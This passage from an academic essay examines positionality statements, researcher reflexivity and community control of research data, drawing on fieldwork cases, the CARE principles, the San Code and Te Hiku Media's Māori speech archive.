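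The *Stakeholder Engagement Booklet*, which the institute produced with UK Ministry of Justice staff, turns this into an exercise. A team first lists the groups that a system could affect and asks which have the most and the least power, then does the positionality exercise. This order is sensible because position is relative. Once the European team has listed fishing families among the least powerful, it can ask whether anyone on the team has ever spoken to one. The text version, the *Stakeholder Engagement Process Activity Booklet (text only)* (2025), adds that engagement with these groups should be continuous.

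The political scientists Soedirgo and Glas (2020), in *Toward Active Reflexivity*, explain how to keep the inward half going too. They want researchers to examine three things throughout a project: their own position, how other people are likely to see it, and the assumptions behind their answers to both. They recommend four habits:

- Write down assumptions about position from the design stage onwards.
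- Before each interview, record how one's position is likely to affect it and why, then note afterwards what happened.
- Ask colleagues, research assistants or participants what they noticed.
- Show some of this work in the publication.

The record kept before an interview is the most distinctive of these because the team uses it to turn a vague worry into a prediction. The team might write that women will speak more openly to a female interviewer. If the women instead speak openly to any interviewer whenever the treasurer is out of the room, the team has learned that debt affects their openness more than the interviewer's sex does, and it can rearrange the remaining interviews. Soedirgo and Glas criticise a study in Lebanon for leaving out this step. The researcher matched interviewers with interviewees by religion, expecting them to get on better, but gave no sign of having tested whether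 they did.

Both authors describe mistakes of their own. Soedirgo, a Christian of Chinese Indonesian heritage, studied hostility towards the Ahmadiyah, a small Muslim sect in Indonesia. She assumed that Ahmadis would speak frankly to her as a fellow religious minority, and that Sunni Muslims who had acted against them would be evasive. When the Sunnis told her that they objected to the Ahmadis' conspicuous worship and their insistence on being called Muslims, she took this for victim-blaming that hid the real reasons. It took her long reflection to see that these remarks helped to explain why people felt threatened by a group that made up less than 1 per cent of the population. Her assumption about insiders and outsiders had nearly led her to miss this central finding.

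Glas, a white Canadian, interviewed officials of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, who readily agreed to meet him. He expected the same at the African Union, but of the 30 embassies he contacted in Addis Ababa, four replied and none agreed to a meeting. Western officials there told him that a white foreigner would have trouble getting access, and he began to rely on personal introductions. He also found that officials in different regions understood "noninterference", a principle in these organisations' rules, differently from each other and from him. He missed this in his first interviews and noticed it when he reread the records he had made before those interviews.

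The noninterference story is good evidence for keeping written records, since without them Glas might not have remembered what he first took the word to mean. The other cases are more mixed evidence, because the researchers learned things that introspection alone would have missed. Glas learned about Addis Ababa from refusals and from people who worked there, and Soedirgo learned from her research assistant that interviewees probably thought her young and naive, which she had not considered. These are also researchers' accounts of their own successes, with no comparison group that kept no records, so they show that the habits can help but not how often.

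Interviewees can surprise a researcher by taking offence or refusing to meet, but datasets may not produce such surprises. Boyd (2025), in *QUINTA*, offers a set of questions to take their place in quantitative research. She divides a data project into six phases: design, collection, cleaning, exploration, modelling and interpretation. In each phase, the researcher asks who is in the data, how the methods might add to inequality, and what her own position is in relation to the data. During cleaning, for instance, the researcher asks whom she is silencing or amplifying, why, and how she could fix it.

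Boyd tries this out in her study of the #metoo movement on Twitter. The activist Tarana Burke had founded the movement in 2006 with women of colour in mind, but the hashtag spread after a tweet by the actress Alyssa Milano in 2017. Earlier researchers had mostly collected tweets at random or from a general stream, which favoured the loudest voices. Boyd started from Burke's and Milano's accounts and followed the chain of mentions to other people who had used the hashtag. She then mapped the links between hashtags. Analysts often simplify such a map by deleting the tags with the fewest links. Boyd did this in one version. In another she deleted #metoo itself, which made tags such as #metooqueer, #metoomuslim and #metoodisabled easier to see.

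The result is valuable as an example of a reflexive question changing an analysis. Boyd asked whom the standard method would erase and chose another, which avoided an erasure that Boyd could only have apologised for in a paragraph at the end. The result doesn't show that these communities were larger or more influential than earlier researchers had thought, because removing the biggest item on a map is bound to make the small ones more visible.

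The questions exposed two gaps that Boyd could not close and left to future work. She kept only tweets in English, which she acknowledges silenced users of East Asian languages in particular, and her results included no Indigenous communities in the United States. She also warns that QUINTA could itself become a "fig leaf" if people used it carelessly. Still, if the European team had asked her questions while cleaning its data, it might at least have noticed that its table of applicants had no column for the borrowing group.

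## Whether positionality statements do what is claimed for them

The European team could write its strong statement only because it had already found its mistakes. Most authors have not found theirs. An argument for asking authors to write positionality statements has to cover them too, and it needs four premises.

1. Authors can know how their position affected their work.
2. They will report this truthfully.
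3. Readers can use the report to correct for the influence.
4. The gain to readers outweighs the harm to authors.

When all four are true of a paper, its authors have a good reason to include a statement. A journal that requires a statement in every paper needs all four to be true of nearly every paper, which is much harder to show.

In *Positionality statements are relevant for all research*, Pownall and Cordoba, two psychologists at British universities, argue that the statements are as useful in statistical work as in interviews. They say that writing a statement makes researchers ask whose perspectives they have left out, shows readers decisions that usually stay hidden, and keeps researchers thinking about ethics after a committee has approved the project. But the first and third are benefits of reflexivity, which a private notebook would provide just as well, so only the benefit to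 readers requires publication.

A commenter on an article by Pownall and colleagues asked what someone who studies the gaps between prime numbers could put in a positionality statement. Pownall answered that a scholar whose career rests on one hypothesis may handle data differently from a scholar who thinks the existing literature is wrong. Other commenters pointed out that a paper on prime gaps contains no data and that its proofs can be judged by their steps alone. They were right about proofs, and the exchange suggests that the value of a statement depends on how much of the reasoning a reader can check without knowing anything about the author. This is a better test than whether people did the research, which is true of all research.

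In *Positionality statements in science*, Karhulahti (2024) proposes, roughly, that the more a study depends on one person's unrecorded decisions, the more likely that person's position affected the result. An ethnographer, for example, writes down only a small part of what happens in front of her, and nobody can recover the rest. Karhulahti therefore recommends positionality statements for some studies but opposes making them compulsory.

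### What authors can know about themselves

Savolainen, Casey and colleagues (2023) argue in *Positionality and Its Problems* that nobody can write a credible positionality statement, because the position that distorts the research also distorts the statement. If learning about credit from banks led the European team to think of borrowers as individuals, the same training would influence what the team thought to disclose, and its statement would not mention group lending.

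The geographer Gillian Rose reached a similar doubt from the opposite political direction. *Situating knowledges* (Rose, 1997) describes her tape-recording an interview with a Scottish, working-class arts worker in an arts centre café. When a friend of his walked past, he laughed and said he was being interviewed for Radio 4. Rose couldn't tell what he meant. He might have been referring to the tape recorder, his own self-consciousness, or her middle-class English accent, since Radio 4 is a national BBC station that sounds English. Later she wasn't sure whether he had said Radio 4 or Radio Forth, a regional commercial station. She had meant to write both their positions into her research, but found that she didn't know what they were.

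Rose criticizes an ideal she calls "transparent reflexivity", which requires a researcher to see clearly both her own motives and her place in every relation of power around the project. Other feminist geographers had recommended this as a way to avoid Haraway's god trick. Rose replies that anyone who could do it would be seeing everything after all, and calls it a "goddess-trick". She also doubts that there is a finished self to look at, because people's sense of who they are depends partly on others and changes during the research. She quotes Erica Schoenberger, who interviewed company directors and wrote about the effect of her gender, "I am not sure how I would know".

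This is a convincing case against demanding a complete account, but it is less damaging to a partial one. People seldom notice their own accents until somebody reacts, and Rose learned from the joke that hers might matter, though not how much. The European team similarly learned about the five-member rule from a treasurer's complaint. Rose still supports reflexivity, and she wants researchers to leave visible gaps where their understanding ran out. The arts workers she studied would hardly ever say what their videos and slide shows meant, and preferred to talk about how they made them. When she wrote about their work, she tried to explain this refusal without supplying the missing interpretation.

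A harder problem is that "our position affected our results" is a claim about what would have happened if other people had done the study. Specialists disagree about whether researchers' opinions affected the estimates in the immigration experiment, although there were 71 teams to compare. An ordinary team has one study and nothing to compare it with. Even the strong savings-group statement is partly a guess, because the team knows that it counted individuals, but its training in bank lending is only a plausible explanation for that choice.

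Karhulahti would accept this and treat such claims as hypotheses, some of which will turn out to be wrong. For instance, a foreigner who codes medical interviews from South Korea may miss signals that are obvious to Koreans and notice things that Koreans take for granted. If she writes down these possibilities before she starts, she can ask a Korean colleague to code some of the same interviews and see where their coding differs. This is a good answer to Savolainen and colleagues for the influences she thinks of, but not for those that don't occur to her.

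For those, Savolainen and colleagues would rely on other scientists. They argue that reducing bias depends on the integrity of a collective search for truth, not on the biographies of individual scholars. They want fairer competition between researchers, freedom in what scholars contribute, and strict standards of openness about methods. This would work well in the savings case if the right person took part. If the European team published its data, a statistician in Nairobi who knew about group lending could see at once that the table had no column for the group, without knowing where the researchers grew up.

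If nobody who would notice the error reads the paper, its critics all share the oversight, which was Harding's complaint about ordinary peer criticism. Savolainen and colleagues are right that a positionality statement is unnecessary when the collective process would have caught the error anyway. When it wouldn't have, a sentence about the team's training in bank lending might prompt some reader to look at the table again. The team can publish both that sentence and its data, though the data will usually be more useful.

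### Whether they will say it

An author may know how her position mattered and still leave it out. Ménard, writing with colleagues, gives an unusually frank example from her own work. She wrote a book about local practices of reciprocity in Sierra Leone without mentioning that she had spent years of her childhood there. She now says that full transparency would have required it, because her past affected how people saw her and how open they were with her. A visit by her father in 2012 had strengthened those relationships. She considered these facts too personal to publish, so she scattered pieces of the story through the acknowledgements and did not connect them to her fieldwork.

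The facts she omitted bear directly on the subject of the book, since people who had known her family might have treated her as someone they already shared obligations with. Readers could not have guessed this. Ménard adds that many anthropologists have personal ties to the countries they study and rarely explain them. She had good reasons for the omission, and it was not dishonest in any ordinary sense, but an argument that relies on authors' candour has to allow for decent people who have good reasons to withhold relevant facts.

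Co-authors and referees also put pressure on what authors disclose. Ménard and colleagues recommend that authors who feel exposed describe personal matters more abstractly. One researcher had talked to her interviewees about her partner and about raising her children. The suggested wording for the paper was that motherhood and marriage, as a "shared experience", had made trust easier. This is true and protects her family, but it omits the children's race, which the essay elsewhere describes as relevant to how interviewees treated the researchers. In another paper, only the white author based in the United States named her race, while her European co-authors wrote about bicultural backgrounds. Differences between their statements would therefore reflect how much each author was willing to reveal.

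Karhulahti replies that science already depends on statements nobody can fully verify. Readers cannot be sure, for example, that a paper reports every excluded participant. The comparison is fair up to a point, but exclusions are easier to check. An investigator who suspects that the European team dropped some borrowers can ask for the original file. If she suspects that the team's friendship with the app's developers made it lenient, she may confirm the friendship but will find no record of the leniency.

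Authors may be less tempted to disclose selectively if they write their positionality statements before the study begins. An author who writes hers afterward knows which disclosures would cast doubt on her findings, and may choose a harmless one instead. Karhulahti compares early statements to preregistration, in which researchers publish their plans before seeing the data, and notes that some journals review a study's plan before the work begins. Reviewers could then respond to the statement while the team still had time to hire a different interviewer. Authors who write early could still lie or leave things out, but they would have less idea which omissions would help them.

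### What readers do with the information

To correct for an influence, a reader has to know its direction and roughly how large it is. "None of us is Kenyan" gives neither. One reader may suppose that Europeans trust software that works like their own banks, and discount the team's praise of the app. Another may suppose that Europeans go to Africa expecting to find injustice, and discount the team's criticism. The disclosure then leaves the two readers disagreeing more than before. Schroeder and colleagues therefore have reason to worry that readers fill the gaps in bare disclosures with stereotypes.

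No published experiment seems to have tested how positionality statements affect readers' judgments, though one would be fairly easy to run. The organisers could give several hundred people a report that the loan app had approved 60 of 100 women, and ask how many of the women probably received money. Some readers would get no statement, some a list of the authors' nationalities and sexes, and some one sentence saying that the authors had learned about credit from banks that lend to individuals. If only readers in the last group asked how the loans worked or lowered their estimates, engagement would have helped where disclosure had not. Replacing "European" with "Kenyan" in an otherwise identical report would measure the effect of stereotypes. Until somebody runs such an experiment, the third premise and the plausible objection to it both remain untested.

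Leaving out a positionality statement doesn't prevent stereotyping, because readers can still guess an author's background from their name. Bass, one of Ménard's co-authors, is a Black woman whose European surname comes from a slave plantation in the United States. When she interviewed members of Black and African organisations in Germany, those who had seen her name were surprised when they met her. Readers could make the same mistake, and a short statement could correct it. The correction is useful if race matters to the research question.

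Savolainen and colleagues' third objection is that personal disclosure undermines the practices that keep the assessment of research impartial. A referee who learns an author's religion or politics can no longer judge the paper without that knowledge. This is a small problem at FAccT, since cautious authors leave the statement out of the version that referees see. Elsewhere, Ménard and colleagues report, referees comment on the statements and ask for more. After publication, a reader may trust a paper because its authors share her politics. She could often have guessed their politics from the topic, but a statement gives her more evidence.

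Readers would also learn more from a positionality statement if they knew who had done what. *Considering Contribution Statements in Visualization and HCI Research* (Solen, Willett and McNutt, 2026) discusses short notes, common in medicine, that list which author designed the study, collected the data or wrote the text. A positionality statement about "the team" doesn't give this information. If one member of the European team had spent years as a treasurer, that experience would matter a great deal if she had done the interviews, but very little if she had only checked the arithmetic.

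Solen and colleagues' own positionality statement shows that a disclosure can be useful without being intimate. They write that two of the three are early in their careers and that they have a vested interest in receiving credit for their work. Yet they recommend only that authors consider contribution statements, and that institutions continue not to require them. This caution is more believable because their interest would have pushed them the other way. One commenter on Pownall and Cordoba's article favoured such professional details, writing that a researcher's doctoral supervisor and funders would be more revealing than skin colour or sexual orientation. That is probably often true in AI ethics, where authors seldom reflect on their industry ties.

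### What a statement can cost its author

In 2008 Mark Fathi Massoud, a legal scholar born in Sudan, interviewed for a permanent university post. A senior professor whose opposition would have ended his application asked about his immigration to the United States, his childhood and the languages he grew up speaking. The interview ended before he could discuss his research. Massoud knew that American employment law prohibited questions about ethnicity and national origin, but he needed the job, so he answered every question.

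Massoud (2022) opens *The price of positionality* with this story to show how questions about a scholar's background can displace questions about the scholar's work. He thinks positionality statements can strengthen both the data and the theory in a paper, but he complains that very few researchers in socio-legal studies write them, and that those most likely to do so are women, members of ethnic minorities, or both. He asks everyone else to write them too.

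The same sentence in a positionality statement can also harm one author more than another. Ménard and colleagues report that some critics in the United States use the term "me-search" to discredit Black sociologists who are personally close to what they study, and that women, especially Black and Indigenous women, are more often asked for longer positionality statements. Their evidence is a 2024 workshop at which eight researchers compared experiences. Most of the eight had already sensed that they faced demands other researchers didn't, but none could verify this alone. Their comparison is reason enough to take the pattern seriously, but they couldn't measure it because they had no collection of referees' reports on other people's papers to compare with their own.

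Positionality statements can put some authors at risk. *Positionality practices and dimensions of impact on equity research*, a paper on engineering education, notes that researchers with marginalised or relatively hidden identities face extra decisions about how open to be. Solen and colleagues summarise a finding by Singh and colleagues that compulsory statements can force people to reveal something stigmatised, with lasting damage to their lives and careers. Ménard and colleagues mention researchers whose families might disown them. They also describe scholars living abroad on temporary visas who study their illiberal home countries and could face prosecution or persecution. A statement that is safe now may become dangerous after a change of government, and its author cannot withdraw it from a published, freely available paper.

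Hostile readers do look for these passages. The writer behind the newsletter Reality's Last Stand describes posting an "especially absurd" example on X, in which a paper's authors called themselves "cis-gender menstruating individuals who identify as intersectional feminists". Online mockery is less harmful than losing a visa, and one post is little evidence of how often such mockery happens. Nobody seems to have counted how many researchers have lost funding, jobs or legal status because of what they wrote in a positionality statement. The researchers most at risk may have kept quiet, so a count of published statements would miss them.

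Making the statement voluntary protects authors less than it appears to. The University of Michigan's *Positionality Statements in Brief* encourages scholars to disclose as much or as little as they like, but silence becomes informative once disclosure is normal. Suppose that 10 of 100 authors in a field have a stigmatised attribute and never mention it. If no one else mentions it either, an author picked at random has a 10 per cent chance of having it. If 80 of the other 90 write statements which show that they don't have it, the chance for an author picked at random from the 20 who are still silent is 50 per cent.

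If everyone wrote statements, as Massoud proposes, minority scholars would no longer stand out for having written one, but readers would notice what scholars with something to hide had left out. Authors can avoid this by mentioning only attributes that affected a decision in the study. If no one lists sexual orientation in papers about credit scores, readers can't infer anything about an author from its absence.

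By this standard, the fourth premise is true of only some statements. The European team risks almost nothing by writing that none of its members has lived in Kenya, and this could help a reader. A gay researcher on the team would risk a good deal by mentioning his sexuality, particularly if he hoped to return to a country that punishes homosexuality, and readers of a paper on loan approvals would gain nothing from knowing it.

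### When a confession restores authority

The fourth premise covers only harm to authors. Gani and Khan, two scholars of international relations at British universities, are more concerned about harm to everyone else. In *Positionality Statements as a Function of Coloniality* (2024), they argue that a white researcher who declares her privilege can strengthen the hierarchy she is apologising for. Their argument has a historical part and three claims about how the statements work.

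Gani and Khan say that anthropologists developed the reflexive method so that white researchers could study non-white people more ethically, and that it therefore assumed the researcher would be white. They also trace the method to the Enlightenment's respect for people who can stand back and reason about themselves. Here they draw on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who describes how Europeans, after colonising the Americas, came to divide humanity into the rational and the irrational. On their account, an author who announces her bias also shows that she is rational enough to have noticed it.

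The first of the three effects is legitimacy. Admitting a limitation gives the author a better claim to the truth and marks her as a critical scholar. If she also describes her closeness to the people she studied, she becomes hard to criticise. Gani and Khan give an example from diversity training at a British university, where actors performed a scene about a timid student from Hong Kong whose white classmate converts her to women's rights. Tutors who were women of colour objected to the stereotype. The director replied that ninety students in Hong Kong had seen the scene and none had complained.

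The second effect is redemption: confessing to an advantage relieves the guilt of having it, even if nothing changes. Confessing also lets the author bring this up on her own terms before anyone else can, and listeners who see that she is upset may prefer to drop the subject.

Gani and Khan consider the third effect the worst, and call it a hidden power move. They borrow J. L. Austin's observation that saying something can itself be an act, as when an official pronounces a couple married. They argue that repeatedly linking whiteness with power helps to maintain that link. On a panel about free speech, a white academic remarked that as an educated, upper-middle-class white woman she had more power than an undocumented migrant or a woman of colour. Women of colour were in the audience, and Gani and Khan say her remark stripped them of their achievements and their equal standing in the room.

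The historical part of the argument is the weakest. White anthropologists devised the method for their own use, which is a reason to check whether it serves other people badly, but not evidence that it does. Massoud thinks it can serve minority scholars well. The three effects, however, don't depend on the history.

Gani and Khan's evidence about the effects of positionality statements consists mainly of experiences that women of colour described to them, or recognised when the two presented their argument at a conference in 2019. Such accounts are good evidence of how a remark came across but poor evidence of what the speaker intended, so Gani and Khan go too far when they write that a panellist's remark was meant as a power move. Their main argument depends only on the effect of such remarks. They also hold that people who have never been on the receiving end will find this effect hard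 to see, a standpoint claim that is quite plausible. Others could test for the effect by asking listeners to rate the authority of a speaker and of her colleagues of colour, with and without the positionality statement.

A white researcher might object that she looks blind to her privilege if she leaves it out and asserts it if she mentions it. Gani and Khan answer that she should do something about her privilege. They take up the philosopher Barbara Applebaum's advice to think about complicity instead of privilege, but they don't want longer confessions of complicity either. They ask for reflection and humility, followed by "material and intellectual reparations", though they don't work out what these would be for a particular study.

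They still value much of reflexivity, such as when researchers examine how others might use their work to justify harmful policies, or criticise their own institutions. They also defend autoethnography, in which a writer studies her own experience, because she isn't using somebody else's life to learn about herself. They concede that some women of colour, through their class, caste or religion, can gain from a positionality statement as white women do. A Brahman researcher could gain in this way by confessing her advantages over Dalit interviewees.

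Ménard and colleagues accept the account of the method's origins but describe the effects a little differently. They call the shortest statements "non-performative" because these don't disclose the power relations they are supposed to analyse. They add that such statements can give an illusion of commitment to equality without creating the conditions for it. This is compatible with Gani and Khan's view, since a confession can make its author look good without making anyone more equal.

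Subramani, writing in *PLOS Global Public Health* in 2026, applies a related criticism to global health and bioethics. In her view, "thin" statements help scholars to secure moral innocence. Scholars acknowledge their power but go on benefiting from it, and the acknowledgement becomes a comfortable story about themselves. Like Gani and Khan, Subramani wants attention to complicity, which she treats as work that is never finished. Her criticism of "thin" statements leaves room for those that come with a change in behaviour. If the European team wrote that the borrowers had gained nothing from their interviews, Subramani would ask whether it planned the next round on the same terms.

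A positionality statement can be useful to readers even if its authors wrote it to feel innocent. If the team mentions its training in bank lending only to feel better, a reader can still use the information. The criticism is most damaging when the statement contains only an acknowledgement.

### Where the two sides agree

Savolainen and colleagues want to protect impartial science from positionality statements. Gani and Khan say they disagree with positivist critics of positionality, and they regard the ideal of the impartial observer as part of the problem. Yet both groups think that researchers can't remove a bias by announcing it, and that the announcement may make it harder to judge the work on its merits. Savolainen and colleagues fear that readers will judge the researcher instead of the work, while Gani and Khan fear that readers will excuse the researcher. Gani and Khan also want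 to give marginalised students something to cite when they refuse to write a statement, a refusal that Savolainen and colleagues would presumably welcome.

Defenders of the statements concede much of this. Pownall and Cordoba call brief lists of identities tokenistic, and Karhulahti describes the "shopping list" as a misunderstanding of what a statement is for. *The Retreat to Positionality Statements* (2026), a critique in *Theory & Psychology*, describes positionality as authors disclosing personal characteristics that may have influenced their work. That definition fits many published statements, but it covers only disclosure, which hardly anyone in this debate defends on its own. Feminist scholars are also reconsidering the practice. *Positionality Powers*, a paper for an August 2026 conference, asks whether the statement is a useful feminist method.

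The remaining disagreement is about engagement. The European team's recount of the loans by borrowing group is the kind of correction that Savolainen and colleagues want from science, and anyone with the records can repeat it. It also meets part of Gani and Khan's demand, because the team acted on what it had learned instead of apologising for being European. Savolainen and colleagues would put the recount in the methods section and delete the sentence about who the authors are, while Karhulahti would keep that sentence if it told readers where else to look. The experiment on readers could settle which view is right about the savings groups, but not whether the team owes anything to the treasurer who found its mistake.

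## Sharing decisions with the community studied

The treasurer found the European team's mistake, but the team decided whether to believe her, whether to recount the loans and what to publish. Advocates of shared authority think humility requires researchers to share decisions like these with the community.

Two arguments support this view, one about knowledge and one about rights. The first, which is also the case for deference, is that a team that always keeps the final say will sometimes overrule community members who are right. The second is that borrowers have a claim to decide how others use records and interviews about their lives, even if they sometimes decide badly. Evidence about accuracy bears only on the first argument. A group may be entitled to withhold its records even though doing so makes the team's figures worse.

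### Degrees of authority

Writers on public participation have long ranked arrangements by how much power they transfer. Sherry Arnstein's "ladder" of 1969 already separated token consultation from delegated power. A similar ranking for the savings groups might look like this:

| Arrangement | What members can do | What the team still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Tell the team what worries them about the app | Everything else |
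| Checking the interpretation | Object to the team's reading of their interviews | The question, the data and whether to accept an objection |
| Co-authorship | Draft, dispute and refuse to sign | Often the question and budget, if members join late |
| Joint control of the question | Insist on counting groups before anyone counts applicants | Half of each major decision |
| Community control of data | Refuse access, limit uses or withdraw records | Only what the agreement allows |

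*Co-Constructing Alignment* (Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues, 2026) belongs near the top of this table. The researchers recruited 12 people through their academic networks to record occasions when an AI research assistant's response didn't fit. In workshops of about three hours, the participants proposed ways for users to correct such systems. Two of the researchers then sorted the material into themes. This is a sensible way to collect ideas, but it leaves the interpretation to the researchers, even though the study was about giving users more say.

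Researchers can also share authority at one stage of a study and keep it at another. Uny, Chasima and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the use of solid fuels for cooking and household air pollution*, gave phones to 19 residents of informal settlements in Malawi and Kenya, who photographed how people cooked. The residents grouped the pictures into themes and chose which ones to publish. Those in Mukuru, a Nairobi settlement, didn't want their discussions recorded, so the researchers took notes. Three researchers, two based in Scotland and one in Malawi, did the final coding. The whole team discussed the themes, but nobody from the Kenyan team coded the Kenyan material.

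Shared control of the research question usually depends on who receives the grant. In *Towards equitable partnerships in global health research*, Alemu, Berhanu and colleagues (2025) describe four of their own long collaborations. In Ethiopia, the Gates Foundation first funded a London institution, which passed on some of the money. The latest grants went to two Ethiopian universities, and the London institution had a smaller role. In Uganda, Makerere University picked the research areas and group leaders before Swedish researchers joined. These changes moved authority between institutions, but a professor in Gondar may still be an outsider in a village an hour away.

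### Writing with the people concerned

Ajmani and colleagues' paper on epistemic autonomy is a good case for making community members at least co-authors. Ajmani, the first author, is a cisgender woman, and the paper acknowledges that she can understand the epistemic injustice trans women face only second-hand. The evidence therefore comes from her two co-authors, both trans women, who each tell three first-person stories. Talia Bhatt has run online communities, and Michael Ann DeVito is a professor who studies trans people's experience of technology. In an ordinary interview study, Ajmani would have chosen the quotations and explained what they meant.

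One of DeVito's stories is about how she changed a finding as a co-author. In a project on trans people in online spaces about eating disorders, her colleagues kept leaving out the results on trans women because they saw no clear narrative in them, even though other trans people were already on the team. In one afternoon, DeVito and the project's leader recast those results as a contrast with transmasculine participants' experience, and that contrast became the paper's focus. DeVito thinks her seniority helped, and a junior co-author with the same insight might have lost the argument.

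An earlier project, a study of how Hijra in Bangladesh use technology, went worse. DeVito, who joined the study, was trans and her colleagues were South Asian, so she assumed that together they understood the culture. For background she relied on the standard book, by a cisgender anthropologist from New York who treats Hijra as a third sex. South Asian trans women later told her that many people labelled Hijra consider themselves trans women, and she now regrets citing the book. In Ajmani and colleagues' account, the team's combined experience of being trans and being South Asian did not substitute for the experience of being Hijra.

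For a later study of dating apps, DeVito made the transfer of authority part of the study's design. Discussions and design decisions had to put the needs of trans women first, especially Black trans women. The researchers followed this rule even where they might have chosen otherwise. The rule went further than co-authorship because it bound the team before anyone knew which decisions would be awkward.

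These are two people's accounts of their own experience, without their colleagues' versions. They can't show how often a co-author rescues a finding, or what Ajmani would have written from interviews with the same women. They do show that a team can add a member without giving her authority.

### Te Hiku Media and Māori speech

Te Hiku Media is an example of a community controlling its own data. It is a charitable broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand and, according to RNZ (2024), belongs collectively to five iwi, or Māori tribes. It built software that turns spoken Māori into text, and technology companies then tried to buy the rights to its data. Gazibara reports in *Big Tech threatens Maori language rights* that Te Hiku refused. McGill Library's *Indigenous Rights and Data Sovereignty* quotes Te Hiku's Keoni Mahelona on the prospect of colonisers taking the language and then trying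 to "sell it back to us".

The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* puts the archive at around 1,000 hours of speech. Contributors consented to the use of their recordings and still own them. Te Hiku's licence, named after the Māori idea of guardianship, forbids anyone to use its tools for discrimination, surveillance or tracking. RNZ's release lists further conditions on the use of recordings: nobody may profit from access, only material already broadcast is included, and any reuse needs agreement. The tools will also be reviewed for how well they handle dialects and names no longer in use.

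The case shows that technical work is possible under community control. It doesn't show that Te Hiku's software is more accurate than a company's would have been, though someone could test this on recordings of the same speakers. The licence protects only what Te Hiku holds. *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI’s grab for Indigenous knowledge* (Hill, 2026) reports the technologist Amber Craig's concern about AI systems that extract Indigenous knowledge without consent, a practice no single archive can prevent.

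Māori writers don't all agree on what control should mean. Craig describes information as something people look after rather than own, while Te Hiku's contributors keep ownership. The two may be compatible if ownership is the legal way to look after information. But Taiuru complains that discussions of Māori data sovereignty have usually ignored traditional Māori models of property in favour of European ones, and proposes five new licences based on Te Hiku's original. An outsider who promises to respect Māori control still has to find out whose rules apply to a particular recording.

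### The CARE principles and the San Code

The CARE principles for Indigenous data, which Stephanie Russo Carroll and colleagues set out in a 2020 paper, turn similar demands into general requirements. They complement open science rules, which make data easy to find and reuse but do not address who benefits.

- Collective benefit: Indigenous peoples should gain from the data, for instance through better services or better information for their own governments.
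- Authority to control: they should govern data about their people, lands and knowledge, including the terms of access.
- Responsibility: those who work with the data should show how their use supports Indigenous self-determination, and help to build the skills this needs.
- Ethics: the rights and well-being of Indigenous peoples should come first at every stage, including later uses that nobody planned.

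San leaders in South Africa issued the San Code of Research Ethics in 2017, after researchers had spent decades studying their people's genes, language and knowledge of plants. The code requires respect for the community as well as for individuals, so a researcher may not publish private information just because one person supplied it. It also requires honesty, which includes explaining the study in plain language. Justice and fairness mean involving San people and agreeing beforehand on what they will get from the work, such as training or paid roles. Care means that research should meet local needs and be of a high standard.

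The San Code also requires researchers to take their proposals to the San Council and follow its procedures from the first idea to publication. If they break the code, the San can refuse to work with their institution again. The CARE principles don't specify whom a researcher should ask or set a penalty for violations. Neither the code nor the principles have the force of law by themselves, and a scientist who downloads an old dataset may never need the Council's cooperation.

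Kenyan savings groups have no such council. Before collecting any records, the European team could still borrow the method by asking each group who may agree on its behalf and what would happen if the team broke its promises.

### A statement about the partnership

Global health researchers have proposed a statement in which a research team reports how it shared its decisions, unlike the identity-based statements common in AI ethics. They want to address "parachute research", in which scientists from rich countries collect data in a poorer one and publish with little recognition of local colleagues. *Consensus statement on measures to promote equitable authorship* (Morton, Vercueil and colleagues, 2021) cites an analysis of nine leading journals in which almost 30 per cent of papers on research in low- and middle-income countries had no local author.

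One set of 15 questions is meant for research teams that span richer and poorer countries. Authors have to explain in a statement how the study addresses local priorities, how local researchers helped to design it, how the funding supported those researchers, and whether they had access to the data and helped to interpret it. Other questions cover authorship, training, infrastructure and the safety of participants. Editors get a shorter checklist, which includes whether a local partner is first or last author and, if not, why. In *Equity in global health research*, Saleh, Masekela and colleagues (2022) asked journals to require the statement, and asked universities and funders to require it even when a journal doesn't.

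Suppose the European team replaced "None of us is Kenyan" with this:

> We chose the question and held the whole grant. A Kenyan colleague joined after we had designed the interviews. She conducted them, had access to all the data and is the third of six authors.

A reader can check most of this against the grant and the author list, and nobody has had to disclose their religion or sexuality. It also shows that no Kenyan could have changed the design, but not that the team counted applicants because its members had learned about credit from banks. It therefore can't replace a sentence about how the authors' background affected the analysis.

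The 15 questions also largely leave out the people studied, a gap that matters more in AI ethics. Only the question about safety mentions them directly, and nearly all the others are about researchers. A team could therefore answer every question well even if no borrower had decided anything. *Dignity-based practice in global health research* points out that researchers, whether local or foreign, generally have more power than the marginalised groups they study. Asking how funding "supported" local colleagues is also gentler than asking who controlled it.

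Morton and colleagues know that authors' affiliations are an imperfect sign of fairness, in part because a junior woman in a rich country may have less power than a senior man in a poorer one. They therefore want editors to judge each paper individually.

Recent statements show why the order of authors can mislead. *Physiotherapists are underutilised in health-sector responses to gender-based violence* states that the senior author led the protocol, analysis and writing, but that the authors deliberately gave first authorship to a local physiotherapist. Local colleagues led recruitment and data collection, so this was not a parachute study. But without the statement, an editor who looked only at the order of names would have misjudged who did what.

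*Ethical Guidance for Medical Schools and Medical Students in High-Income Countries* began as a teaching project in Utrecht, and its authors invited colleagues from Ghana only after completing the review's synthesis. They disclose this and say they refused to list anyone from a poorer country who had not been meaningfully involved. That is more honest than making the author list look more inclusive than the work was, but the Ghanaian colleagues still had no part in setting the question.

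### Whether such statements change research

No published study seems to have measured the effects of partnership statements. Taylor, Heinz and colleagues (2024) report in *Authorship reflexivity statements* that six journals had adopted the proposal in some form. They worry that authors will treat the statement as a formality, and were interviewing authors to learn whether writing it had changed any decision.

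The closest evidence concerns a different measure, a journal's policy on authors and reviewers. In 2020 *Global Health: Science and Practice* began encouraging authors to include someone from the country they wrote about, and made it standard practice to use a reviewer from that country. Ricca, Abraham and colleagues (2023), in *Toward decolonizing knowledge production in global public health*, found that the share of the journal's articles with a first author from a low- or middle-income country rose from 18 per cent to 45 per cent. They present this as a comparison of the periods before and after the change, but the figures are for the single years 2019 and 2022. The share was 11 per cent in 2020 and 26 per cent in 2021.

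The rise is large and its timing fits the policy. But the journal's own staff evaluated the policy without a comparison journal, and submissions rose sharply in the same years because of the pandemic. The acceptance rate for papers led from poorer countries stayed at 10 per cent, so any growth in their number came from more submissions. The rate for papers led from rich countries was still higher, at 17 per cent. No one examined whether the new authors had chosen the questions or reached different conclusions.

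A better test would randomly assign teams to answer the 15 questions either when they apply for a grant or only at publication. If the early group gave local partners more of the budget or changed their study designs more often, answering early would have affected the research, which an honest account written afterwards cannot do.

### What a map of participatory AI leaves out

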